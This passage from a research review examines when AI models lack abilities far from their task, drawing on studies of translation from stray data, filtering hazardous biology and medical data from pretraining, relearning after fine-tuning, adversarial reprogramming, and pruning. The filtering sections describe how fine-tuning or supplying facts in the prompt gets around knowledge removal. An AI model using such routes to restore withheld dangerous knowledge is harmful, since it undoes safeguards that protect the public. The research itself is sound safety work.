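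Briakou and colleagues trained smaller versions of PaLM with and without passages containing translations. These passages made up 0.5% of the training examples for the one-billion-parameter model. Replacing them cut its average score for translating French, German, Spanish and Italian into English from 12.5 to 5.1 BLEU. The same change lowered the eight-billion-parameter model's score only from 24.0 to 22.2. The larger model still scored 17.3 when they removed all the non-English text they could detect, although it could translate only languages written in the Latin alphabet. Briakou and colleagues suggest that it made better use of weak clues, such as foreign text that their detector had missed and similarities between languages.

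In *The Role of Mixed-Language Documents for Multilingual Large Language Model Pretraining*, Shao, Tang and colleagues (2026) separated the effects of different kinds of stray text. They trained twelve 1.35-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on English and one other language. Some were trained on ordinary web text in both languages. For others, the researchers first removed every document they could find that mixed the two languages, about 2% of the total. Removing them cut the average translation score from 22.3 to 9.8 BLEU.

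About a seventh of the removed documents contained translations, such as dictionary entries and thesis abstracts in two languages. Putting back only these documents, which made up roughly 0.3% of all the text, raised the score to 20.2. Documents that switched between languages without translating, such as forum discussions, were five times as common, but putting them back raised the score only to 12.4. A developer who checked a random sample of a few hundred training documents could easily have missed the translations.

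### Partial abilities at the edge

The models trained without mixed-language documents also help measure the fuzzy boundary that Drexler allowed for. They learned two languages almost entirely separately, and could partly translate between them when given five example translations in the prompt. Google's network had an easier task with Portuguese and Spanish because it had practised translating both to and from English.

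The mistakes in the new translations were mostly in the details. In one example from Shao and colleagues, a model translated an English sentence about a man who was a hero to "his kids and his wife" into German as "his family and his wife". They found that removing the mixed documents damaged the links between individual words in the two languages, while the links between whole sentences mostly survived. This fits the argument from information, because vocabulary is largely arbitrary. Names and words that look alike in both languages would supply some of the links.

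Tasks that rely less on matching exact words suffered less. Scores for answering questions in one language about a passage in another fell by about 10%, while scores for general understanding and reasoning changed by at most 4%. One small change in the data therefore severely damaged one ability, weakened a related one, and barely affected others. Even among tasks that all involve two languages, distance is best measured by the specific knowledge each task needs.

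### Removing a subject on purpose

If stray data can give a model an ability, removing that data should prevent it. Methods that suppress knowledge after training tend to fail within a few hundred steps of further training, which is a problem for models with public weights, which anyone can train further. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) therefore tried to keep a model from ever learning biology that could help someone make a weapon. They measured the model's knowledge with harmless questions on related topics.

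To filter the data, they first searched every document for terms from a blocklist. If a document contained at least two, they used a small language model to decide whether to remove it. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation needed to train the main model. In a stricter version, they skipped the language model and removed every flagged document, about 8% of the total. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens of filtered or unfiltered text. The models trained on filtered text did about as well as the one trained on unfiltered text on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading.

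Always picking the longest answer on the original four-choice test was right 46% of the time, so a model could beat chance without knowing the subject. O'Brien and colleagues therefore removed questions that other language models could answer from the choices alone. They also made a version that scored each answer separately, so a model could not compare the options. The filtered models did no better than chance on this version.

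The researchers then fine-tuned the models on 305 million tokens of scientific text about the missing topics, and the filtered models showed substantial resistance for all 10,000 steps. Their resistance was more than ten times better than that of methods that suppress knowledge after training, some of which failed even when the researchers fine-tuned the models on ordinary Wikipedia text. However, the fine-tuning was small for a large model, using less than a thousandth as much text as the original training. O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can run 100 steps can usually run thousands more, and they expect that collecting good training text would be harder than running the extra steps.

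Putting the missing information in the prompt was an easier way around the filter. When O'Brien and colleagues included a passage containing the answer, the filtered models did well on the questions, as did the unfiltered one. The filtered models lacked the facts but could still read about them and use them. Filtering also seems to work better for facts than for tendencies. When other researchers filtered out toxic text, the resulting models were sometimes easier to provoke into bad behaviour than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for knowledge that is precise and appears in only a small share of documents.

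Rathi and Radford instead filtered out medical content, and did so more selectively. They trained a small model to recognise medical words and phrases in context, then either replaced these with a blank marker or left them visible but stopped the main model from learning to predict them. The rest of each document stayed in the training data. The main models ranged from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters.

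The largest model trained with blanks predicted medical articles about as well as an ordinary model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation. Removing whole documents was equivalent to reducing the computation by a factor of only about 30. Since this kind of filtering directly prevents a model from learning to predict medical words, Rathi and Radford also tested the models with questions, which are a fairer measure. The filtered models scored close to chance on two sets of questions from medical exams. Their written answers used medical terms but mostly got them wrong; one called bone cysts "a type of bacteria".

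The further a subject was from medicine, the less the filtering hurt the models' performance on it. Models trained on the more finely filtered data did slightly worse in biology, but not measurably worse in the other sciences or in non-scientific subjects. They could tell medical text from other text almost as well as the model trained on unfiltered data, but they had trouble telling articles on neurology from articles on infectious disease.

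Filtering worked better on Rathi and Radford's larger models, whereas removing translations had less effect on the larger version of PaLM. The two results are not directly comparable. Rathi and Radford measured how much computation an unfiltered model would need to perform as badly as a filtered one, and they gave their larger models more data. Briakou and colleagues measured the drop in translation scores and kept the amount of data fixed. Rathi and Radford also suggest that a large enough model might learn a lot from the few examples a filter misses, so filtering could become less effective again at sizes larger than anyone has tested.

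### How hard it is to put the knowledge back

In Rathi and Radford's largest models, medical knowledge was considerably harder to restore when medical words had been filtered out of the training data than when the knowledge had been suppressed after training. The model trained with blanks in place of those words needed 13 times as much medical text as the suppressed model to predict as well as the unfiltered model. The model trained with whole documents removed needed only 1.5 times as much. Larger models needed less retraining relative to their original training.

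These results suggest that the missing knowledge was not latent in the filtered models. Those models would surely still have learned medicine faster than untrained ones, because they could already read English and knew a good deal of biology, but none of the experiments made this comparison.

An experiment on proteins shows more directly that a filtered model must get the missing information from another source. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) tested models that learn from protein sequences much as language models learn from text. Filtering its pretraining data made a three-billion-parameter model worse at predicting laboratory measurements of viral proteins, lowering the rank correlation between predictions and measurements by 0.116. Fine-tuning on a mixture of viral and other measurements roughly halved the gap, to 0.063,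 which was no longer statistically significant. Training the filtered model on the withheld data before fine-tuning eliminated the gap.

*DETER* (2026) found that models needed much more medical text to relearn medicine when medical knowledge had been actively suppressed throughout training than when medical documents or individual tokens had been filtered out of the training data. The suppression changed the models' general performance little, but it also weakened medical abilities beyond the documents the researchers applied it to.

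*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) gives a theoretical reason why filtering alone cannot guarantee slow relearning. With perfect filtering, the weights contain no information about the withheld examples. But the rest of the data may have taught the model features that are useful for the same task, and the arrangement of its weights also affects how fast it learns. In some experiments, the researchers changed the speed of relearning by rescaling part of a model, without changing its outputs or the data it had learned from. The amount of retraining needed is therefore an imperfect measure of what a model already contains. To test whether a model has already learned something useful for the task, researchers should try several training methods, because slow relearning with one might only mean that the weights were poorly arranged for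 that method.

### Inferring what was withheld

Even if a filter removes every statement of a fact, other documents may contain enough clues for a model to infer it. Drexler accepted that inference blurs the scope of what a system knows, but only within limits. *Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein, Choi and colleagues, 2024) tested how much language models can infer from such clues.

In one experiment, researchers chose five well-known cities, including Paris and Tokyo, and gave each a meaningless name such as "City 50337". They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on about 5,000 statements for each city, giving its distance or direction from other places. No statement gave the city's real name, and all the other places were more than 2,000 kilometres away. The researchers also added errors to the distances so that the model could not match them to figures it had memorised. They then asked the model what country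 City 50337 was in or what people commonly ate there. It answered correctly much more often than the baseline, with no examples in the prompt and no written reasoning.

Although the researchers had hidden the city's name, the distances in the training data were enough to identify it. One distance from a known place puts the city somewhere on a circle, a second narrows it to two points, and a third normally determines which one is correct. The model's answers therefore did not go beyond the information it had received, which was spread over thousands of statements.

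They found similar results in four other tasks. Models fine-tuned on the results of single coin flips could say whether a coin was biased. Models that saw only pairs of inputs and outputs from an unknown function could sometimes write out the function and compute its inverse. GPT-3.5 did worse when the researchers instead put up to 200 of the training examples in the prompt, at least when it could not reason in writing. The fine-tuned models had probably made the connections during fine-tuning, so nobody could have seen this happen by reading their answers. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) mentions a related finding, that models fine-tuned to behave in a certain way can describe that behaviour when asked.

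These inferences were unreliable, and the models failed to learn some of the functions at all. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on every task the researchers compared them on, so newer models may well infer more. But the experiment with cities was easier than the problem facing a developer who wants to remove a subject. GPT-3.5 already knew about Paris and its food, and only had to work out which city the new name referred to. If its developers had removed everything ever written about Paris, the model could still have used the distances to locate a point in northern France and guessed at the food from what it knew about the rest of the country, but it could not have worked out the street names.

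Rathi and Radford's models were better placed to fill a gap by inference, since they kept nearly all their biology, but they still scored close to chance on medical exams, though these were small models. Levine and colleagues suggest a much harder test, taken from the AI researcher Demis Hassabis, who asked whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity, as Einstein did by 1915. This is at least conceivable, because Einstein reached the theory largely by reasoning from physics that was already known. By contrast, the names of the laws that Roosevelt signed could not be inferred from anything written before 1931, so when talkie produced them, Levine and colleagues could be confident that later text had leaked into its training data.

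## Experiments that ask a system for something far from its task

The abilities that talkie and the filtered models lacked were usually related to what they had learned. Other researchers have asked systems for something of a different kind, such as arithmetic from a video generator or protein shapes from a model of English. In some of these experiments, researchers only give the system an unusual input, to test whether it shows the ability without further training. In others, they train the system on the new task and compare it with a copy that had no earlier training, to test whether the earlier training gives it a head start.

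### Mathematics in video generators

A video generator turns a written description, often with a starting picture, into a short clip. It is trained to make clips that look right, whether or not any sums in them are correct. That makes it the closest available match to Drexler's vision system that cannot prove theorems. The match is imperfect because a video generator also processes text, and online videos include many mathematics lessons.

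In *Thinking with Video*, Tong, Mou and colleagues (2025) gave mathematics problems to Sora-2, OpenAI's video generator. They put each problem in both the prompt and the first frame, and asked for a clip in which the solution appears on a whiteboard and a voice speaks the final answer. A language model marked the spoken answer and the last frame separately. On 100 problems from MATH-500, a set of competition problems, 92% of Sora-2's spoken answers and 67% of its last frames were correct. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, the figures were 98.9% and 75.7%. Sora-2 scored similarly on new problems with the same structure but different numbers, so it had not simply memorised the answers.

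The whiteboards rarely showed how to reach the answer, which weakens this result as a refutation of Drexler's example. Tong and colleagues examined 115 clips in which both the spoken and the written answer were correct, and found a completely correct written solution in only 16 (13.91%). In another 43.48%, the working was unreadable or the logic was wrong. The remaining clips had sound logic with slips in the writing, had no working, or dealt with problems that needed none, so 13.91% somewhat understates how often the working was good enough. Even so, if a generator regularly gives the right answer after an unreadable derivation, it probably had the answer before it started to draw.

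The likely source is a prompt rewriter. Some video services first pass the user's request to a language model, which expands it into a detailed description for the generator. Outsiders cannot control any rewriter inside Sora-2, so Tong and colleagues tested Wan 2.5, an Alibaba generator that lets users switch rewriting on and off. With rewriting on, the last frames of its videos were right on 78.4% of the GSM8K problems and 74.1% of the questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects. Turning rewriting off reduced both scores to 0%, and reduced the score on MMMU, whose questions come with pictures, from 47% to 2%.

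One problem is to find the number of children in a park with six girls and twice as many boys. The rewritten prompt called for a video of a hand writing "Boys = 2 × 6 = 12" and then the total of 18, with a voice stating the answer. The language model that rewrote the prompt had therefore solved the problem before the generator drew any frames. Without the rewriter, the generator copied the question and then wrote the placeholder from the instructions, "The answer is ... (final answer)".

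The generator was the same in both conditions, so the difference must come from the language component. Poor handwriting can't explain the zeros, because the generator wrote legible numbers when the prompt specified them. However, the rewriter both supplies the solution and describes the scene in detail, which may be the kind of prompt the generator follows best. The 0% score on MMLU suggests that this matters, since random guessing among four options would score about 25%. Without the rewriter, the generator apparently mostly failed to choose any answer. A stricter test would keep the detailed description of the whiteboard and leave out only the calculations.

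Tong and colleagues infer the same explanation for Sora-2 from a different company's product, and they present it as speculation. Their later tests on smaller samples gave mixed evidence. Two other generators, Seedance 1.0 Pro and a small version of Wan 2.2, scored 0% on every text-based test. MOVA, a generator from 2026, answered up to 30% of the GSM8K problems correctly in its last frames and none by voice. Without the same comparison with rewriting on and off, it is unclear which component produced MOVA's score.

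Wan 2.5 as a product can do school mathematics, but its generator, the part that learned from video, shows no sign of that ability. This fits the weakest form of Drexler's claim, that the ability is absent in use. The experiment doesn't show whether the ability is latent, because it didn't include further training of the generator. Tong and colleagues propose training future generators on text converted into videos of handwriting. If such a generator learned mathematics, that would not count against Drexler's claim, because mathematics would have become part of its task.

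### Puzzles that video models partly solve

Sora-2 does much better when the answer is a drawing. Tong and colleagues made 21 kinds of geometry puzzle that a person would solve by eye, such as marking the point where three lines would meet if extended. Each puzzle had five options, so guessing would score 20% on average. Sora-2 scored 40.2% when the researchers took the most common answer across the frames of each clip. Three leading language models of the time that could read images scored between 26.5% and 35.1%.

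One of these puzzles hides the middle of an arc and asks which arc on the other side continues it. Sora-2's pictures gave the right answer 68% of the time, and 90% when the researchers took a vote across five clips. Its spoken answers were right only 12% of the time. In mathematics, the spoken answers were more accurate than the pictures. One would expect this reversal if a language model writes the script in advance, since it can do a sum beforehand but has no access to the finished drawing. A single component handling both kinds of problem should not produce it.

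Google's video model Veo 3 also solves some visual problems. In *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners*, Wiedemer, Li and colleagues (2025) generated more than 18,000 clips covering 62 informal tasks and seven measured ones. The service they used includes a prompt rewriter, which they suspect solved the Sudoku puzzles. For mazes, symmetry and a robot navigation task, they checked that a separate language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, could not reliably find the solution from the picture, so the video model probably solved those tasks itself. Veo 3 found a valid route within ten attempts for 78% of five-by-five mazes, compared with 14% for Veo 2, released a few months earlier.

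Veo 3 could complete visual analogies that involved a change of colour or size. On analogies involving reflection or rotation, it did worse than the one in three expected from guessing, so it was making the same kind of mistake repeatedly. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) found the same split in *Can World Simulators Reason?*, which tested seven video generators on 24 kinds of visual reasoning. Sora-2 and a newer version of Veo solved an analogy based on colour but failed one based on rotation. In a geometry problem, both ignored a point labelled D and drew a new one elsewhere. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored the generators from 0 to 1, and their averages ranged from 0.198 for Kling-v1 to 0.560 for Sora-2.

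In one clip, Sora-2 put a question mark in an unsolved Sudoku cell and later moved the right number into place, which Liu and colleagues took as a sign of genuine algorithmic ability. But they did not control for a prompt rewriter, which could have produced the same clip by giving the generator a script that already contained the solution. Sudoku is therefore poor evidence of what the generator itself can do. The mazes are better evidence, because at least one language model failed them when it worked alone.

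Most of the puzzles that the generators solve are not far from their task, judged by shared knowledge, sub-skills and format. To make any convincing clip, a generator has to keep walls in place, move objects along continuous paths and complete partly hidden shapes. A maze in which a red dot slides along a white corridor requires those skills plus the choice of a route. Patterns from ordinary video also carry over into the new tasks. Veo 3 was better at picking out the objects in a photograph when the prompt asked for a green background than for a white one. Wiedemer and colleagues suggest this is because green screens are widely used.

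These puzzles fall within the fuzzy boundary, where performance drops much as Drexler's account would predict. In the maze test by Tong and colleagues, Sora-2 solved 20 of 50 square mazes but none of the 50 hexagonal or 50 circular ones. Arithmetic is further from the model's task, because a clip can look right even if all the sums in it are wrong.

The scores also depend heavily on how researchers pose the task. Veo 3.1 solved none of the square mazes in Tong and colleagues' test, which required an unbroken red line that touched no wall. The earlier Veo 3 had solved most of the five-by-five mazes in Wiedemer and colleagues' test, which asked for a moving circle and allowed ten attempts. On the symmetry task, the gap between the best and worst wording was 40 percentage points for familiar shapes and 64 for random patterns. A score of zero from one style of prompt is therefore weak evidence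 that a model lacks an ability, and this applies to Wan 2.5's zeros in mathematics too.

### Image classifiers that count squares and read digits

Reading a chess network's moves as letters yields only gibberish, but reinterpreting an image classifier's outputs in a similar way can produce correct answers. In *Adversarial Reprogramming of Neural Networks*, Elsayed, Goodfellow and Sohl-Dickstein (2018) used six networks that sort photographs into 1,000 categories. They placed a small picture containing up to ten squares in the middle of a larger one and read the first ten categories as numbers, so that "ostrich" meant ten squares. They left the networks' weights unchanged and used a training algorithm to adjust only the coloured frame around the small picture until the outputs were correct.

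In the notation of Englert and Lazić (2022), in *Adversarial Reprogramming Revisited*, the aim is to find mappings that make

$$G \approx h_{\text{out}} \circ F \circ h_{\text{in}}$$

Here *F* is the unchanged network and *G* is the new task. The mapping *h*<sub>in</sub> adds the frame to the picture, and *h*<sub>out</sub> renames the categories. The frame is the same for every picture, so it can't contain a list of answers. With a suitable frame, the six networks counted squares with at least 97.6% accuracy and read handwritten digits they had not seen before with 95% to 98% accuracy. They sorted small photographs into ten new categories with 59% to 69% accuracy.

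Strictly speaking, then, the network could read digits in use, because a picture fed through the normal interface was enough to make it do so. It is less clear whether the skill was in the network or in the frame around the digit. Elsayed and colleagues point out that the frame could not do the job alone. If a network only added up its pixels with fixed weights, the frame would shift each category's score by a constant and could not change how the network treats the digit. The network's own processing must therefore contribute, with the frame steering it.

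But the frame had to be trained, by adjusting numbers in the input instead of the network's weights. For a network that takes pictures 299 pixels wide, the frame consists of roughly 266,000 adjustable numbers, and setting them takes a large collection of labelled digits. Elsayed and colleagues also needed access to the weights to work out the adjustments, so someone who could only upload pictures would be very unlikely to find such a frame by chance.

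Comparing trained networks with randomly weighted ones shows how much the original training contributed. Elsayed and colleagues found that, with random weights, five of their six designs read digits with only 10% to 45% accuracy, although the sixth reached 93%. This suggested that learning to sort photographs had been important. Yet when they scrambled the digits' pixels, the trained networks still scored about 97%, even though a scrambled digit doesn't resemble anything in a photograph.

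Englert and Lazić found that much of the weakness of random networks came from their normalisation layers. These layers keep the signals passing through a network at a workable size, but by default they do nothing useful in an untrained network. After Englert and Lazić adjusted them with a single batch of random images, six random networks classified digits with between 72.0% and 91.8% accuracy. The researchers also proved that, in a simple two-layer network with random weights, a suitable addition to the input can make accuracy on an easy two-way sorting task approach 100%, provided the network is no wider than its input. Training on some kinds of data can make this impossible, so the original training may even hinder performance on the new task.

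For comparison, *Pretrained Transformers As Universal Computation Engines* (Lu, Abbeel and colleagues, 2021) reports that a simple linear classifier reached 92% accuracy on the raw pixels of the same digits. The random networks with their learned frames did no better, and the trained networks scored only a few points higher. Most of the skill at reading digits must therefore have come from the labelled examples used to make the frame, together with generic processing that random weights also provide. Counting identical squares may be easier still, since it might take little more than measuring how much of the picture is white.

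Later researchers adapted photograph classifiers to sort DNA sequences and to judge the sentiment of a text, according to Englert and Lazić. All of these tasks involve sorting inputs into a few categories after training on labelled examples, and a choice among 1,000 categories carries at most 10 bits of information. Elsayed and colleagues suggested that networks with loops and memory could be more flexible, because inputs that trigger a few simple operations could in principle be combined into any computation. But most of the skill would then be in the input, as with the codebook for the chess network.

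A claim that a system lacks an ability in use should specify which inputs it covers. It is reasonable to claim that a photograph classifier cannot read digits if the claim covers only pictures that people take or draw. If it covers every possible picture, including those optimised with thousands of worked examples, the claim is false for simple classification tasks such as reading digits. These experiments do not suggest that any picture would make the classifier able to prove theorems.

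### Does training on language help with images and proteins?

Lu and colleagues looked for a head start using a test close to the one described earlier for the chess network. They took GPT-2, which had learned from English text, and froze its main layers so that further training could not change them. They then trained new first and last layers, plus a few small adjustments in between, on images, protein sequences and strings of bits. The parts they trained typically made up less than 0.1 per cent of the network. For comparison, they did the same with a copy whose frozen layers had random weights.

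The network that had learned English usually did better. It read digits with 98.0% accuracy, compared with 91.7% for the random one, and sorted small photographs with 68.2% accuracy, compared with 61.7%. It chose the correct shape for a folded protein from 1,195 options 12.7% of the time, compared with 9.3%. Lu and colleagues also claimed that the frozen language network did about as well as networks trained in full on each new task. They concluded that learning language may enable a network to compute with any kind of data.

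That bolder claim did not hold up. Rothermel, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Don't Sweep your Learning Rate under the Rug*, traced it to the learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the weights. Lu and colleagues had used a single rate for nearly all their tasks, and it was close to the point at which fully trained networks stop learning properly. When Rothermel and colleagues searched for the best rate for each network, the frozen networks fell behind on every task they tried:

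| Accuracy (%) found by Rothermel and colleagues | Frozen, random weights | Frozen, trained on English | All layers trained, starting from random | All layers trained, starting from English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluating nested lists of operations | 38.9 | 46.1 | 57.6 | 56.3 |
| Reading digits | 98.0 | 98.5 | 98.7 | 99.0 |
| Sorting small photographs | 61.8 | 66.3 | 77.8 | 77.7 |
| Sorting grey versions of the photographs, one pixel at a time | 44.2 | 54.7 | 62.0 | 67.8 |

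The last two columns give the fairest measure of a head start, because both networks could change freely. Learning English first helped clearly on the hardest image task and very slightly on digits, but made no real difference on the other two. On three of the four tasks, the network that started from English also needed the fewest training steps to match the frozen language network. Learning language can therefore give a network a head start on images, but not consistently, and Rothermel and colleagues could not say which features of a task make one likely.

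The first two columns suggest that little of the image-sorting ability was latent in the language model. A network whose frozen layers had been trained on English sorted the photographs with 66.3% accuracy after brief training, while the random copy reached 61.8% and guessing would give 10%. More than nine-tenths of the gain over guessing therefore needed no knowledge of English. The new layers learned most of the skill from the labelled photographs, with help from the general design of the network.

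### Practice on meaningless data

English text describes the world, so some of its benefit for other tasks could come from shared subject matter. To rule this out, researchers can train a network on data with no subject matter. In an early example, Lu and colleagues trained a network only on strings of bits. They showed it five strings of 1,000 bits each, then one of the five again with about half its bits blanked out, and the network had to restore the missing bits. They then froze its main layers and gave it the same new tasks as the language network.

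A network that had first practiced on arbitrary bits then read digits with 97.8% accuracy, almost the same as the network that had learned English. Arbitrary bits contain no information about the shape of a seven, so the practice cannot have taught the network anything about it. If the practice helped, it must have taught the network some general operation, such as finding the earlier part of an input that matches the current part and copying it.

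The evidence for that is weaker than it looks. Lu and colleagues compared the 97.8% with 91.7% from their random network. Rothermel and colleagues got 98.0% from a random network with a better learning rate, so the advantage on digits could be the same artefact that undermined the bolder claim. On the small photographs, training on bits raised accuracy only from 61.7% to 62.6%. On proteins, the network trained on bits scored 7.8% and one trained on photographs scored 7.5%, both below the random network's 9.3%. Earlier training can evidently be worse than none when most of the network is frozen, so a trained network is not always a better starting point.

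### How much data a head start saves

Accuracy is an awkward measure of a head start because a gain of five points can be hard or easy to achieve. Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, measured it in data instead. They trained language models of many sizes on English and then on programs in the language Python, and trained others of the same sizes on Python alone. For each model that had started with English, they worked out how much additional Python an untrained model would have needed to predict programs equally well. They called this amount the effective data transferred, *D<sub>T</sub>*, and found that it follows a simple formula when Python data are scarce:

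$$D_T = k\,(D_F)^{\alpha}\,N^{\beta}$$

*D<sub>F</sub>* is the number of characters of Python used for fine-tuning, and *N* is the number of parameters in the model, apart from those that code words and positions. For English to Python, the fitted values were *k* = 19,000, *α* = 0.18 and *β* = 0.38. A model with 40 million parameters and 300,000 characters of Python therefore gets

$$D_T \approx 19{,}000 \times (3\times10^5)^{0.18} \times (4\times10^7)^{0.38} \approx 1.4\times10^8$$

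or about 140 million characters. English saved it from needing roughly 475 times as much Python as it actually received. Hernandez and colleagues read a multiple of about 1,000 off their graph for the same model, so the formula is only a rough guide to single cases. By the formula, a model ten times larger would save about 2.4 times as much.

The formula also gives a way to measure how far apart two tasks are, because a smaller *α* indicates that the two kinds of data are closer together. When Hernandez and colleagues replaced half the English with code in programming languages other than Python, *α* fell to 0.096 and *k* rose to 210,000, while the dependence on model size stayed the same. For the same small model and the same amount of Python, the saving rises to about 550 million characters, nearly four times the saving with English alone.

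In this notation, *D<sub>T</sub>* is zero when earlier training gives no head start and negative when it does harm. When the smallest models, with about a million parameters, had more than 100 million characters of Python to learn from, they did worse if they had learned English first. Hernandez and colleagues call this ossification, because the earlier training seems to leave the weights less able to adapt. They did not investigate whether better settings would have prevented it, and larger models may behave differently.

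English and Python are not very far apart, though. Programs contain English words and comments, both kinds of data are text, and English web pages can include stray pieces of code. *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2024) points out that Hernandez and colleagues tested only this one direction and did not vary the amount of earlier training. It proposes a formula for the loss that includes both stages:

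$$L(p,f) = \left(A\,p^{-\alpha} + G\right) f^{-\beta} + E$$

Here *p* is the amount of earlier training, *f* is the amount of fine-tuning, and *E* is the error that no amount of either can remove. The exponents are separate from those in the previous formula. As *p* grows without limit, the first term in the brackets disappears, leaving only *G*, the transfer gap. A large *G* means that even after unlimited earlier training, the model would still have a lot to learn from fine-tuning.

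The two terms in the brackets correspond roughly to the two stronger grades of absence. If earlier training gave no head start, more of it would not lower the loss, and *A* would be zero. An ability could instead have a large *G* and a positive *A*, meaning that the trained system lacks it but would learn it faster than an untrained one. This seems to have been true of the language network when it was taught to sort images one pixel at a time. A developer therefore can't safely assume the strongest grade of absence, even between text and images, and has to measure it for each pair of tasks. A developer can more reasonably expect a distant ability not to be latent, provided the test includes an untrained copy. The best example so far of absence in use is the generator inside Wan 2.5, which produced correct answers on a whiteboard only when a language model had already worked them out.

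## Experiments that narrow a general model

Many specialised systems now start as general-purpose models, so they will lack abilities far from their task only if specialisation removes them. Experiments on small networks, robot controllers and translation models suggest that it sometimes does. How thoroughly it removes them depends on the method, and few researchers have checked whether an ability that no longer shows up in tests is really gone.

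### Why developers start broad

Developers often adapt a general model because they have too little data to train a narrow one from scratch. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *MAPS*, note that recordings of robots at work are too scarce to train a large control model on their own, so developers start with a model that has already learned from the web. Another possible reason is that some narrow skills are very hard to learn except as part of a broader set. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, designed an artificial task to show how this could happen.

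Each input in their task was a string of 68 bits. The first four were control bits, and each had its own group of four among the other 64. The network had to discover which bits belonged to each group. In the simple subtasks, only one control bit was on, and the right answer was 1 if its group contained an odd number of ones and 0 otherwise. For example, the answer for the group 1, 0, 1, 1 was 1 because it contains three ones. In the composite task, all four control bits were on, and the network had to work out whether the 16 bits in the four groups contained an odd number of ones altogether.

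Odd-or-even questions are hard to learn because a network that uses only 15 of the 16 relevant bits is right half the time, the same as guessing. Until it has found all 16, its errors give it almost no information about how to improve. There are about 490 trillion ways to pick 16 bits out of 64, compared with only 635,376 ways to pick four.

The researchers trained 40 networks on an equal mixture of the four simple subtasks and the composite task. Of these, 27 learned the composite task within two billion examples, most of them in fewer than 200 million. They then trained 40 networks on the composite task alone, and none of them learned it.

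The likely explanation is that a network that has learned the simple subtasks can solve each group in one layer and combine the four results in the next, so it never has to find all 16 bits at once. Consistent with this, networks with only one hidden layer learned the composite task less often, in 19 of 40 cases, and much more slowly. They still did better than networks trained only on the composite task, so the division of work between layers can't be the whole explanation.

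Michaud and colleagues call the task "fairly contrived" and don't know whether real tasks show such strong effects. They note that in many fields, developers can train a good specialised model on data from that field alone. Self-driving cars, for example, do not need to learn from a broad collection of text. The simple subtasks are also parts of the composite task, so they are about as close to it as another task can be. The experiment supports training a system on every part of its task, but it gives no reason to think that a good coding model has to know Roman history, even though today's coding models do.

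### Cutting out what the task does not need

Starting with a broad model would matter less if developers could later remove the abilities they don't need. The most direct way is pruning, which means deleting parts of a trained network. Michaud and colleagues pruned networks that had learned two separate composite tasks of the same odd-or-even kind, along with their simple subtasks. They tried to keep one composite task and remove the other.

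The researchers switched off each neuron (one of the network's units) in turn, measured how much the error on the wanted task changed, and deleted the neurons that made the least difference. Accuracy on the wanted task soon dropped, but 1,000 steps of further training could restore it. That is too few steps to learn the task from scratch, so the pruned network must have kept part of the mechanism. But even after the deepest cuts that the wanted task could survive, a little retraining often restored some ability on the unwanted task too. The two tasks shared neurons, to a degree that varied with the network's random starting weights. In some networks, the tasks were separate enough that pruning for one reliably removed the other.

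Pruning worked better when the researchers first trained the network for another 10,000 steps on the wanted task while charging it for the neurons it used. The quantity to be minimised was

$$L+\lambda\sum_{g}\sqrt{\sum_{i\in g}\theta_i^{2}}$$

where *L* is the loss on the wanted task, *g* runs over the neurons, and the *θ<sub>i</sub>* are the weights into and out of neuron *g*. This has the same form as *L* + *λC*, the formula for Drexler's cost argument, with the cost counted roughly in neurons. Ordinary weight decay pulls less and less on a weight as it shrinks, so it seldom removes anything completely. The pull of this penalty on a neuron doesn't weaken as the neuron's weights shrink, so a neuron that doesn't reduce the loss enough goes all the way to zero. After this training, the researchers could prune the network more heavily, and they could not recover the unwanted task at any level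 of pruning. In a small network, then, a real price on unused parts did remove an irrelevant skill, as Drexler expected.

Michaud and colleagues also pruned a real language model, Llama-3.2-1B, to specialise it in predicting Python programs, and then retrained it briefly. This method needed less data to reach a given quality at a given size than training a small model from scratch, whether or not the small model was trained to imitate a larger one's predictions. But once they had retrained the pruned model, deleting neurons at random worked about as well as deleting those that seemed least relevant to Python, which suggests there was no separate set of Python neurons to keep. They tested the pruned model only on Python, so the experiment doesn't show which of its other abilities survived.

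These experiments also raise the question of whether a narrow model can be as strong as a general one. If a large model is mostly a collection of separate mechanisms for separate tasks, developers should in principle be able to transfer the relevant ones to a small model. But if its abilities come from a single general method of reasoning, there may be no narrower mechanism to transfer that works as well.

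### What robot training does to vision and language

Many robot controllers start as vision-language models, which are language models that also accept pictures. Developers train such a model on recordings of people operating a robot, until it produces movements in response to a camera image and an instruction. This training can badly weaken the model's other abilities, although developers don't intend it to.

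Yu, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *TwinBrainVLA*, measured how training on robot data damaged Qwen3-VL, a vision-language model with four billion parameters. Before this training, the model scored 88.87% on POPE, a set of yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in a picture. After training on robot data alone, it scored 0.04%. Mixing in an equal amount of general data, consisting of questions about pictures, did not prevent a steep decline.

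Guessing would score about half on the second test, but the model scored far below chance, as Wan 2.5 did with its zero on multiple-choice questions. The model probably almost never gave a usable yes or no, perhaps because it had learned to produce only movements. If so, the test shows little about what it can still recognise.

A fairer test lets the robot respond by moving. In *Don't Blind Your VLA*, Kachaev, Kolosov and colleagues (2025) built simulated scenes with several boards, each showing a symbol, and instructed the robot to put a carrot on a particular one, such as the board with the yield sign. They placed the carrot where the robot could always grasp it, so failures mostly came from choosing the wrong board. They tested OpenVLA, a seven-billion-parameter controller, and compared it with the vision-language model it came from, which answered in words. The last column of the table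 gives results for a version of OpenVLA that they trained further with a method meant to repair its vision.

| Correct choices (%) found by Kachaev and colleagues | Original vision-language model | OpenVLA | OpenVLA after repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colours | 69 | 69 | 82 |
| Shapes | 59 | 40 | 48 |
| Odd or even numbers | 45 | 43 | 42 |
| Laundry symbols | 37 | 30 | 29 |
| Traffic signs | 48 | 29 | 28 |
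| Arrows | 47 | 26 | 24 |
| Weather icons | 62 | 32 | 27 |
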